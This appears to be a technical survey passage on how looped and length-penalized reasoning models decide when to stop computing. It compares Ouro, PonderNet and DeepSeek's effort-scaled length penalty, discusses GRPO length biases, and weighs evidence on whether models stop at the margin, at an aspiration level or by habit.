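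In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro, a family of language models that can run up to four loops for each token. Later loops usually predict the next token better, so they receive more weight, which gives them more training and improves them further. This feedback continues until the model always uses all four loops. To prevent this, the first stage of training adds an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL term with a uniform prior over the loops. This is the limit of PonderNet's formula as $\lambda$ goes to zero, where the penalty per step also goes to zero.

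Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for extra computation because they wanted the difficulty of the input to decide when the model stops, without "any global compute preference". In a smaller model, they compared the uniform prior, which adds no such penalty, with the kind PonderNet uses. The uniform prior gave a lower training loss, and the gap widened as the other prior favored early stopping more strongly. It also gave better accuracy for the same average number of loops.

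An objective with no penalty on computation can still make a model stop sooner than it otherwise would. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) describes Ouro's entropy bonus as a way to encourage earlier exits, since without it the model would always go to the last loop. Entropy is highest when every exit is equally likely, which with four loops means an average of 2.5 loops.

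Applying each objective to the problem with losses of 0.69, 0.05, 0.045 and 0.045 shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. These are the stopping probabilities at which each objective is lowest, with $\beta=0.01$ for PonderNet, 0.05 for Ouro and an entropy weight of 0.001 for RL-Halting:

| Objective | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss plus 0.00105 per step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
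| PonderNet, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| Task loss plus 0.023 per step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| PonderNet, $\lambda=0.9$ | 0 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| Ouro, first stage | 0 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| RL-Halting | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

A network trained with a pure computation penalty of 0.00105 takes three steps on average, and so does one trained with Ouro's objective, which has no such penalty. The average alone is therefore not enough to tell which network was trained with the penalty.

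The two objectives have different optima when every loop predicts a token equally well. With any penalty per loop, the model should stop after the first, but under Ouro's first-stage objective it should be equally likely to stop after each of the four. In use, Ouro stops when the accumulated probability of stopping reaches a threshold that the user sets, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would make two loops although one would be enough.

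Mishra and colleagues found something close to this in the released models, which stopped mostly after two or three loops and almost never after one. They attribute this to the entropy bonus, which applies to each token separately and so pushes easy and hard tokens toward the same spread of stopping times. They instead apply the KL term only to the average distribution across a batch of tokens. An individual token can then stop early or late with confidence, as long as the batch average stays close to the prior.

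This change brings back a kind of price. Write $\bar\pi(d)$ for the share of the batch that stops after loop $d$ and $\pi(d)$ for the prior's share. The slope of the new objective is the same as if every token that stopped after loop $d$ had to pay

$$\beta\ln\frac{\bar\pi(d)}{\pi(d)}$$

on top of its own loss, up to a constant. If 70% of tokens stop after the fourth loop and the prior allots it 25%, then with $\beta=0.05$ each of them pays about 0.05. All tokens face the same charge, so only those that gain enough from the fourth loop should use it. No engineer sets this price directly. It rises and falls with demand, like a congestion charge.

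Ouro's own training has a second stage, and this one does contain something like a fixed price. Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate, the part that decides whether to continue. For each token they measure the improvement $I$ that the latest loop made to the loss, and they train the gate to continue with probability

$$w=\sigma\big(50\,(I-0.005)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, as in Graves's halting unit. The gate should lean toward continuing if the latest loop improved the loss by more than 0.005, and toward stopping if it improved the loss by less. This compares a marginal return with a price, although the return is that of the loop just finished and a maximizer would need to know about the next one.

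The comparison also gives a probability of continuing rather than a strict cutoff. That probability is 44% even if the latest loop improved nothing, and an improvement of 0.05 raises it only to 90%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the second stage increased accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 loops.

Of these designs, the second-stage gate comes closest to basing the decision to stop on marginal return. The gate can't measure the true improvement when the model is in use, because that requires the correct next token, so it estimates from the hidden state whether the latest loop was worthwhile. The figure of 0.005 is fixed in its weights, as $\tau$ is in Graves's networks. Users who want less computation can lower the threshold on the accumulated stopping probability, which makes the model stop sooner but leaves the 0.005 figure unchanged.

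## What length-penalized reasoning models are trained to maximize

Developers who want shorter reasoning use a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens, because reasoning models have no halting unit to penalize. Training applies this penalty once, to the finished answer, and so reinforces stopping where the high-scoring answers stopped.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.00001. If a 3,000-token answer and a 12,000-token answer are both correct, they score 0.97 and 0.88, so training favors the shorter one. But if the shorter one is wrong, it scores −0.03, and training favors the longer one. Over many questions, this should teach a model to write more only when that raises its score.

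### A price that falls with requested effort

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash, which it deployed in September 2026, with a price of this kind. Each training prompt includes an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100. For an answer with $\ell$ reasoning tokens, right or wrong, DeepSeek adds this term to the reward:

$$r^{\text{len}}=-\min\left\{C_{\max},\;k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}$$

$L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, and $C_{\max}$ is the most that any answer can lose. The coefficient $k(b)$ falls exponentially as the requested effort rises:

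$$k(b)=k_0\exp\left(-\frac{b-b_{\min}}{\tau}\right)$$

Raising the effort level by $\tau$ divides the length penalty per token by about 2.7. The algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same question at the same effort level, so a long high-effort answer isn't judged against a short low-effort one.

Below the cap, the price per token is $k(b)/L_{\text{norm}}$, and the best length is where the marginal return equals it. To see how this length depends on effort, DeepSeek assumes that the marginal return itself falls exponentially, as $a\,e^{-\ell/s}$, where $s$ is larger for problems on which returns fall more slowly. Setting the return equal to the price gives

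$$\ell^*\approx s\ln\frac{a\,L_{\text{norm}}}{k_0}+\frac{s}{\tau}\,(b-b_{\min})$$

The best length therefore increases linearly with effort, and it increases faster when $s$ is larger. The quick and slow problems used earlier to compare stopping rules have returns of this form, with $s$ at 4,000 and 16,000 respectively. Each step up in effort would therefore add four times as many tokens on the slow problem as on the quick one.

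Raising the effort from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on eight reasoning benchmarks. On MathArena Apex 2025, this added 57,000 tokens per answer and raised accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. On the easier AIME 2026, it added 6,800 tokens per answer. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and did not fall on any of the eight benchmarks.

The larger increase on harder problems fits the formula, but a model that multiplied every length by 2.5 would produce much the same pattern. A maximizer's lengths should grow by a larger factor on problems where returns fall slowly. The observed lengths grew by a factor of 3.0 on Apex and 2.5 on AIME, which is weak evidence of maximization.

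The straight line fits less well. If length rose evenly between effort 25 and effort 100, answers at effort 60 would be about two thirds as long as those at 100, and answers at 80 more than four fifths as long. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, settings between 60 and 80 use less than half the tokens of the maximum setting while keeping most of its accuracy. A defender of the maximization reading could reply that returns don't fall exponentially at great lengths, so a small reduction in the length penalty there makes many more tokens worthwhile.

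On coding tasks, DeepSeek tested the model with three agent programs on two benchmarks. Higher effort always produced longer runs, but accuracy was only loosely related to length and sometimes plateaued or fell. The drops are a problem for the view that the model is a maximizer, because a model that writes more and succeeds less would score higher if it behaved as it did at the lower effort setting. Some of the drops may be noise, since DeepSeek ran each task only three or eight times.

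DeepSeek gives two more reasons why actual lengths may differ from those that maximize the reward: agents take varying numbers of turns, and comparing answers within groups alters how strongly training changes the model.

The derivation also fails above the cap, where further tokens add no penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.00001 per token, capped at 0.3. Without the cap, the best length on the slow problem is about 25,800 tokens, for an expected score of 0.38. With the cap, the penalty stops growing at 30,000 tokens. A model that continues until its chance of success is close to the 80% ceiling can then expect a score of about 0.50, so a maximizer should continue as long as its chance of success is still rising. On the quick problem, it should still stop at about 12,000 tokens, for a score of 0.64. A maximizer under a capped penalty can therefore look like a system that continues until it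 reaches an aspiration level.

In the last stage of training, after reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the model to imitate more than 40 teacher models, many of them presumably trained by reinforcement learning with the length penalty. The released model may have learned its stopping behavior from them, but imitating teachers is a different objective from maximizing reward minus a length penalty.

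### Prices, budgets and targets

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the general goal of length-penalized training as performance minus a weighted penalty for computation. In practice, researchers often use rewards with a different form.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a reward with a length penalty of 0.5 times the fraction of the maximum length that the answer uses, so each token lowers the reward by the same amount on every question. The maximization reading assumes this kind of reward.

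Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only correct answers. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, and a correct one scores

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\left(\frac{\ell-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in Graves's halting unit. With $\alpha=0.1$, a 7-billion-parameter model shortened its answers on a set of mathematics problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lost one percentage point of accuracy.

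The penalty for an extra token depends on $\alpha$ and rises as the model's answers become more similar in length. For an answer of average length, one more token adds about $\alpha/(4\,\text{std})$ to the penalty. With $\alpha=0.2$, that is 0.00005 if the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 if it is 100. If all the correct answers shrink by half, their penalties stay the same.

Arora and Zanette prove that in an idealized setting, where the model can always produce a correct answer, the best policy keeps full accuracy for any $\alpha$ below 1. This is because even the longest correct answer scores more than a wrong one. Real models can't always find a correct answer, and then leaving wrong answers unpenalized changes where a maximizer would stop. Take the earlier curve for the chance of success, but with a ceiling of $A$ instead of 0.8, and suppose that correct answers lose a fixed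 $c$ per token. The expected reward is

$$A\,(1-e^{-n/s})\,(1-cn)$$

The ceiling multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best length. With $s=4{,}000$ and $c=0.00001$, the best length is about 12,500 tokens whether the ceiling is 80% or 1%. If wrong answers also lost $c$ per token, a maximizer would write about 12,000 tokens with an 80% ceiling and answer immediately with a 1% ceiling. A model trained with a length penalty only on correct answers may therefore be maximizing its expected reward when it keeps working on a question it will almost certainly get wrong.

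*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalizes each token more heavily on questions that the model usually gets right during training. The penalty applies to right and wrong answers alike, and the objective is still reward minus a penalty. After training, the model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before. We can't infer from that increase whether the model weighs marginal returns, because the engineers had already set a lower penalty per token on hard problems.

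The length penalty can also vary within a response. Chang and colleagues penalize only the tokens that come after the model first reaches its final answer. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) reduce the penalty by up to 10% for steps that set up the reasoning and raise it by 10% for exact repetition. This shortened responses by about 3% without changing single-attempt accuracy.

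A hard token limit works differently, because a maximizer has no reason to save tokens below it. The ThinkPrune method cuts answers off at 4,000 tokens, then at 3,000 and finally at 2,000. Yet Xiang and colleagues found that the ThinkPrune model used 2.81 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, a tendency it may have inherited from the model it started as. It also did not learn to stop at the limit. It averaged 5,369 tokens on competition problems when Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, allowed it about 32,000. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also describes a softer limit, in which the penalty grows gradually once an answer passes a threshold.

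The L1 method trains a model to write the number of tokens the user requests. Its exact version discourages stopping either early or late, much as PonderNet's prior does. Xiang and colleagues found that this version used almost the same number of tokens on hard and easy problems. A second version treats the requested number as a maximum.

In their own method, Li and colleagues choose a target $L_t$ for the average length and deduct $\lambda(\ell/L_t-1)$ from the reward for any answer whose length $\ell$ exceeds $L_t$. During training, $\lambda$ rises when the average length is above the target and falls when it is below. The method is based on a standard result in optimization that maximizing accuracy under a limit on average length is equivalent to maximizing accuracy minus a suitable penalty per token.

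Their reward differs from this by not penalizing tokens below the target or the length of wrong answers, which already score −1, the minimum the program allows. On a small model with a target of 4,000 tokens, the method cut length by 62.7% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, length fell by 57.8% and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

| Design | What lowers the reward | Is it reward minus a price? |
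|---|---|---|
| Constant price | Every token, by the same amount | Yes |
| Price set by requested effort | Every token, up to a cap | Yes, below the cap |
| Price that rises with the solve rate | Every token, by more on easier questions | Yes, with a separate price for each question |
| Penalty on correct answers only | Length in correct answers | Partly, since wrong answers are free |
| Hard token limit | Failing to finish within the limit | No, it sets a budget |
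| Requested length | Missing the length in the prompt | No, it sets a target |
| Target for average length | Tokens above the target, at an adjustable rate | Approximately, with a price that training finds |

### Length changes that the reward doesn't ask for

Even when the reward has the right form, the learning algorithm can itself push length up or down. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that trained R1, divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division creates a bias.

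Suppose the reward depends only on correctness, and two correct answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens have the same advantage. Training reinforces each token of the shorter answer four times as strongly, which favors brevity in correct answers. If both answers are wrong, training discourages each token of the longer one only a quarter as strongly, which favors length in wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model with standard GRPO and with a corrected version that removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards. With standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected version limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on test problems. Liu and colleagues argue that the same bias may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers during training. They also found the bias in all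 five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm. The formula for PPO contains no such division, so the objective in a paper can differ from the one in the code.

Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards causes a separate problem when there is a length penalty. Suppose a model gives 16 correct answers to a question, half of them short and half long, and the long ones get 0.01 less reward. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1. If half the answers of each length are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the gap in advantage between short and long correct answers falls from 2 to about 0.02.

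On questions that the model always gets right, the size of the penalty therefore hardly matters. Arora and Zanette show this for rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The advantage of the shortest answer is

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}$$

for every value of $\alpha$. When they trained a model with this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out of their method. *LEAD* (2026) points out that the same cancellation occurs when every answer is wrong. It probably also helps explain how Xiang and colleagues halved token use with a coefficient of 0.0000001, which by their formula takes less than 0.002 from a 16,000-token answer. Anyone who wants to calculate where a maximizer would stop needs to know the price, but the price in the reward may be far from the pressure that training applies.

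DeepSeek describes another cause of length bias. To save time, its system starts training on finished answers while others are still in progress. Short answers finish first and dominate the early training batches. DeepSeek limits how many answers from each dataset can be in progress at once, and can discard some of the early short ones so that the model doesn't learn to be too brief.

Without a length penalty, a model's reasoning can become either shorter or longer during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained with standard GRPO to answer questions about audio ended up writing almost no reasoning. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning but had no length penalty, length grew without limit. R1 was also trained without a length penalty, and its answers became longer.

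### When accuracy collapses along with length

Sometimes a model loses accuracy because its reward favors brevity too strongly. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a setting in which long correct answers earned no reward, the same as wrong ones. The model learned to answer very briefly, and its accuracy dropped. A maximizer might do the same, since no long answer could earn a reward.

Other collapses are harder to explain as maximization. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps under each of 11 rewards. One reward deducted a fixed amount per token, reaching 0.3 at the limit of 8,192 tokens. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the test problems with 5,553 tokens on average. After 400 steps with this reward, it solved 86.8% with 3,279 tokens, but after 1,200 steps it solved only 68.0% with 561.

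Under the reward formula, the untrained model scores about 0.68, the model at step 400 about 0.75, and the final model about 0.66. These scores are rough, because the token counts include the final answer, which the penalty doesn't cover, and the test problems differ from the training problems. Still, they suggest that training first raised the score and then pushed it below where it started. If so, the final model reasons too briefly to maximize its reward.

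Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to length penalties on wrong answers. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the penalty slightly favors shorter wrong ones, and this adds up over many steps. When all 16 answers are wrong, they differ only in length, and GRPO turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized push toward shorter answers. At a solve rate of 20%, about 2.8% of groups are entirely wrong. In Lee and colleagues' simplified case of two wrong answers, the advantage always has a size of exactly 1. The push therefore doesn't shrink as the lengths get closer, but it also doesn't grow without limit, although they describe it as explosive.

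Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. In three of the eight, the weight on wrong answers was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, against 0.3 for correct ones. These three are doubtful evidence because the formula printed for them deducts less from a long wrong answer than from a short one, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The other collapse was in one of the two runs with a fixed penalty on correct answers only, where accuracy fell from 88.8% to 59.6%. Lee and colleagues attribute this collapse to correct answers becoming too short.

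Penalizing wrong answers doesn't always cause collapse. Xiang and colleagues did it without collapse, but they trained for only 100 steps, and the runs with small weights on wrong answers lasted at least 400 steps without collapsing. DeepSeek's formula also penalizes wrong answers, and V4.1-Flash did not collapse. DeepSeek says it subtracts the average reward within each group. If it doesn't also divide by the standard deviation, a small penalty stays small.

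Lee and colleagues' remedy applies the length penalty only to correct answers and adjusts its weight during training. The weight rises by 2% per step while accuracy is maintained and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more. The resulting model solved 88.4% of the test problems with an average of 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than at the start of training. The adjustment gives the training process something like an aspiration level, since it increases the pressure for shorter answers only while accuracy is good enough. The trained model need not use such a standard to decide when to stop.

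## Whether trained models stop at a level, at the margin, or by habit

A trained model could stop when another token would add less than the penalty for using it, when its answer reaches an aspiration level, or by habit. A model that stops by habit responds to features that accompanied long or short answers in training, regardless of how good its answer is or what another token would add.

The common finding that models think longer about harder problems is consistent with stopping at a level, at the margin, or by habit. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short puzzles to seven reasoning models and 120 people, who had to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. After adjusting for the length of the text, Arthur found that every model wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer, with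 correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. A maximizer would do this if extra thought helped more on harder puzzles, and a satisficer would do it if its confidence grew more slowly on them. A model that stops by habit could do it too, if the harder puzzles resembled training problems with long answers.

Wasted tokens are also hard to interpret. If training didn't penalize length, a model loses no reward by writing useless tokens, so lost accuracy, but not waste, can show that it stops in the wrong place by the standard of its training. Most of the research uses small open models with no known length penalty in their training. Many of them were trained to imitate R1's answers, and R1's own rewards did not penalize length.

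### Where more thought cannot help

Graves penalized computation when training networks to predict Wikipedia text. For the network whose behavior he plotted, each step added a penalty of 0.006 to the prediction loss. That network took no extra steps on two ID numbers, although it was very uncertain about their digits. Graves finds this unsurprising, because more computation can't improve the prediction of a random digit.

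A network that made the best tradeoff between accuracy and a penalty for each step would also stop after one step. If all ten digits are equally likely, no amount of computation raises the chance of guessing the next one above 10%, so a second step isn't worth even a tiny penalty. A network that computed until it was 50% confident would have continued to its step limit.

However, this result comes from one network on one passage, and ID numbers appear in the same format throughout the dataset. The network may have learned only to move on quickly after a digit inside an ID tag. Testing it on random strings in an unfamiliar format would show whether it relies on that habit or estimates whether another step will help.

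Reasoning models have done the opposite on questions that nobody can answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions that leave out essential information, such as what six apples cost when no price is given. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on these questions as on well-defined ones. They often noticed the gap early but, instead of committing to that judgment, kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter answers and quickly identified the problem.

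An aspiration level would explain this result well, since a model that keeps computing until its confidence in an answer is high enough will continue for a long time if there is no answer. Habit is also plausible, since a model whose training questions all had answers would never have been rewarded for saying that one didn't. The result is not evidence against the view that models stop when the benefit of another token no longer exceeds its penalty, because R1 and the models distilled from it were not penalized for the tokens they used.

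The same test would be more informative on a length-penalized model, provided that its training also penalized the length of wrong answers. Such a model should give up quickly if it stops when the expected benefit of writing more no longer exceeds the length penalty. If training penalized only the length of correct answers, the model could write a long wrong answer without penalty. The shrinking failed attempts of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that some recent models do give up sooner on hard problems, but those problems have answers.

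*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) gives a better idea of where a maximizer should save tokens. It compares short and long attempts at the same question by models not trained to control length. On easy questions, accuracy was high at almost any length, and on the hardest it was low at any length. On questions that a model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of correct attempts and fell for attempts that were much shorter or longer. A model that responds to the marginal return should therefore make its largest cuts on the easiest and hardest questions.

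Average results for length-penalized models don't reveal whether the models stop where the reward, minus the penalty, is highest. The training method in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, which combines fine-tuning with an adaptive length penalty, shortened the answers of two Qwen3 models by 28% and 40% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 points. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), adding a length penalty to the reward often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't fit the difficulty of the problem. But lower accuracy doesn't show that a model failed to maximize the penalized reward, because a maximizer also gives up accuracy that takes too many tokens to get. Researchers would have to show that the model cut tokens on questions where they would have improved accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty, or kept them where they did not.

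### How much accuracy models lose by thinking too long

Even a model that pays nothing for tokens can stop too late, if further reasoning leads it to abandon a correct answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often this happens. At any point $t$ in an attempt, let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the model would be right if it had to answer immediately, and $\Phi_t$ the probability that it will be right if it continues to its usual end. Let $\lambda$ be the price per token and $K_t$ the number of tokens still to come. The value of continuing is then

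$$\Phi_t-\pi_t-\lambda\,\mathbb E[K_t]$$

Suppose the model has a 75% chance of being correct if it answers now and a 78% chance if it writes another 5,000 tokens first. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the extra tokens add a penalty of 0.05, which is more than the 0.03 gain, so the model should stop. If the penalty per token is halved, the total is only 0.025, so it should continue.

Predicting whether an attempt will end correctly is not enough to decide when to stop. Two attempts may both have a 50% chance of ending correctly if continued, while an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second, so stopping immediately would improve accuracy only in the first.

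In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on the mathematics problems of MATH-500. Every 512 tokens, they copied the attempt, ended the copy's reasoning and asked for an answer. They found 379 points at which the model already had a correct answer and generated four new continuations from each. On average, continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

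This measures only the harm from continuing, because it leaves out the points where the model was wrong and further reasoning could have corrected it. To measure the net effect, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's own stopping points with those of an oracle that used the correct answers to stop each attempt at its best checkpoint. The oracle, which no real stopping rule can outperform on the same attempts, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model.

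Judged by accuracy alone, these models stopped close to the best point available to them. That fits a maximizer that puts no penalty on computation, but it also fits a habit of writing at length. If stopping late rarely makes a correct answer wrong, accuracy hardly depends on exactly when the model stops.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why other studies make long reasoning look more harmful than it is. Those studies often plot accuracy among the attempts still running at each length, but attempts at easy problems finish early, leaving the harder ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Improved answers added 20.0 points, but losing the attempts that had finished, most of them correct, subtracted 24.4. Across the six models they tested, every drop in accuracy among unfinished attempts came from this change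 in which attempts remained, not from worse answers.

### How many tokens models could save

The oracle saved 39% of the tokens while improving accuracy, so the models came much closer to the best accuracy than to the shortest reasoning that would reach it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found a similar surplus of reasoning by asking for an answer after every sentence. Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer while reasoning on only 32% of questions. It wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. When the task was to choose a tool from a fixed set, the model kept the choice it made before any reasoning in 97.7% of cases.

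Reasoning at length about a choice that almost never changes looks like habit, because a maximizer that was noticeably penalized for computing would soon learn to choose the tool immediately. But Datta and colleagues identified the last change in hindsight, and a model can't know that its answer is final until it has checked it, so some of that reasoning may be checking.

Zhou and colleagues showed that such checking can help a model recover from a false correction. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer instead. The model was correct only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it continued to reason.

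Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models can detect when to stop but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. Their search explores several continuations at once and keeps those with the highest average probability under the model. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter distilled model got 92% right with this search, averaging 2,609 tokens per answer, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens with ordinary sampling. When the marker that ends the reasoning appeared on a path the search kept, it was usually the model's most probable next token.

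The search selects a different line of reasoning as well as stopping earlier, which probably explains why it gained eight points while the oracle, which could only cut existing attempts short, gained at most 2.5. The token counts cover only the returned answer, not the paths the search discarded. Huang and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the model's probabilities contain information about which short answers are sound, but not that the model uses this information to decide when to stop.

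*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) compared attempts of the same length to test whether the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker predicted that a correct answer would last. In the original Qwen3-4B, this probability predicted little better than chance. The result favors habit over stopping at a level or at the margin, because a model that stops when its answer is good enough, or when more reasoning would add little, should be more inclined to stop once it has a correct answer that will last.

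Brown and colleagues then took 1,000 of the model's attempts at 50 problems and found the point in each after which the answer no longer changed. They trained the model to be more likely to stop after that point and less likely to before it. The labels ignored correctness, so they also trained the model to stop after reaching a wrong answer that no longer changed. After training, the model's stopping probability did predict whether a correct answer would last, and the model used 40% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with a loss of half a point of accuracy.

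Dividing the accuracy lost by the tokens saved puts these results on one scale, in percentage points of accuracy per thousand tokens. Stopping earlier is worthwhile if saving a thousand tokens is worth more than that many points. In the table, the oracle and the rule based on repeated answers come from Zhou and colleagues. The probe, which predicts whether the model's current answer is final, comes from Datta and colleagues, and the other rows come from Brown and colleagues.

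| Way of stopping earlier | Accuracy | Tokens | Pays above this price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 7-billion-parameter distilled model | 77.5% → 80.0% | 3,015 → 1,836 | Pays even at zero |
| Stability training, Qwen3-8B | 95.7% → 95.5% | 5,112 → 3,135 | 0.1 points |
| Stability training, Qwen3-4B | 95.2% → 94.7% | 4,829 → 2,904 | 0.3 points |
| Stronger stability training, compared with the row above | 94.7% → 93.7% | 2,904 → 2,356 | 1.9 points |
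| Probe, Qwen3-4B | Up to 2 points lost | 500 saved | Up to 4 points |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-4B | 95.2% → 87.7% | 4,829 → 3,115 | 4.4 points |
| Stopping when answers repeat, 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model | 77.3% → 65.5% | 2,808 → 1,625 | 10 points |

A maximizer penalized one point per thousand tokens would accept the savings from the milder stability training but refuse any further cuts. The original Qwen3-4B therefore stops later than that maximizer would, but nothing suggests that it was ever subject to such a penalty.

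The stability training also shows that a model can stop near the optimum for a token penalty without being trained with one. With one point deducted from its accuracy per thousand tokens, Qwen3-4B scores 90.4 before the training and 91.8 after it. Brown and colleagues instead taught the model to recognize a settled answer, which is closer to an aspiration level. Researchers who saw only the averages might have concluded that the model was trading accuracy against length.

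### Features that should not affect when to stop

Habit is easier to detect when researchers change something unrelated to the quality of the answer. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, changed the first word of the reasoning in three distilled models. These models tend to reason at length when they begin with "Okay" or "Alright" and briefly when they begin with "To" or "First".

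The first word might affect the length of the reasoning only because it leads to different text. To rule this out, the researchers took the first 200 tokens of an existing attempt at a school mathematics problem, replaced only the first token, and had the model continue from there. In the smallest model, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. In attempts that began with "To" or "First", changing the first word to "Okay" lengthened the remaining reasoning from 48 tokens to 510.

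Liu and colleagues traced the effect to a small share of later positions, where the next token depended heavily on the first token. When they stopped the model from looking back at the first token from those positions, the difference in length between attempts that began with "Okay" and those that began with "First" shrank by 51–96%.

This is the strongest evidence for habit in any of these studies. The problem and almost all the working were the same, so neither an aspiration level nor a trade-off between accuracy and length explains why the model wrote three times as much. But the result may reflect imitation more than a general feature of reasoning models. Distilled models are trained to predict R1's text, and if R1's longer answers tend to begin with "Okay", writing more after that word may be correct by the standard of that training. To find out whether a length penalty removes the effect,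 researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a model trained with one by reinforcement learning.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, can also delay stopping. In Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues' *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model solved 85.6% of the MATH-500 problems at full precision and averaged 5,200 tokens. After one quantization method reduced its weights to 3 bits, it solved 47.0% and averaged 23,400 tokens. With 4-bit weights, accuracy and length stayed close to the original.

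The extra reasoning often didn't help. At full precision, the model made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it had reached the correct solution but failed to give it as its answer. With 3-bit weights, it made 265 errors and had reached the correct solution in 139 of them. Rounding affected larger models less, but QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning instead of distillation, also wrote more when its weights were rounded aggressively.

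Satisficing or maximizing could also explain why a model reasons for longer after such damage. The damage makes the model less sure of its answers, so it would continue for longer if it had an aspiration level for confidence. A maximizer with free tokens would do the same if the extra reasoning helped. To test whether the extra reasoning helped, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the probability of 50 tokens that express doubt or open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". This shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average, and accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

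Their explanation requires neither a penalty on computation nor a set level at which the model stops. Rounding changes the model's predictions most where it is unsure which token should come next, and a word like "wait" is a likely candidate there. Small errors then make the model more likely to choose such a word, and each one starts another line of reasoning. Training never involved the rounded network, so the result is evidence of how the model tends to stop outside its training conditions, not of how well training worked.

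### Inputs longer than those in training

A network that has learned to take a fixed number of steps should fail on inputs that need more. Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet networks on the parity task using lists with 1 to 48 nonzero numbers, then tested them on lists with 49 to 96. The networks were still almost perfectly accurate, and they took about five steps, compared with about three on the original version of the task.

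The networks therefore hadn't learned a fixed number of steps, but the result doesn't show whether they weighed a penalty for each step or stopped at a set level. Even at the highest penalty that PonderNet's priors implied, 0.023 per step, two more steps add less than 0.05 to the loss, while guessing adds 0.69, so a maximizer and a satisficer would both take the extra steps.

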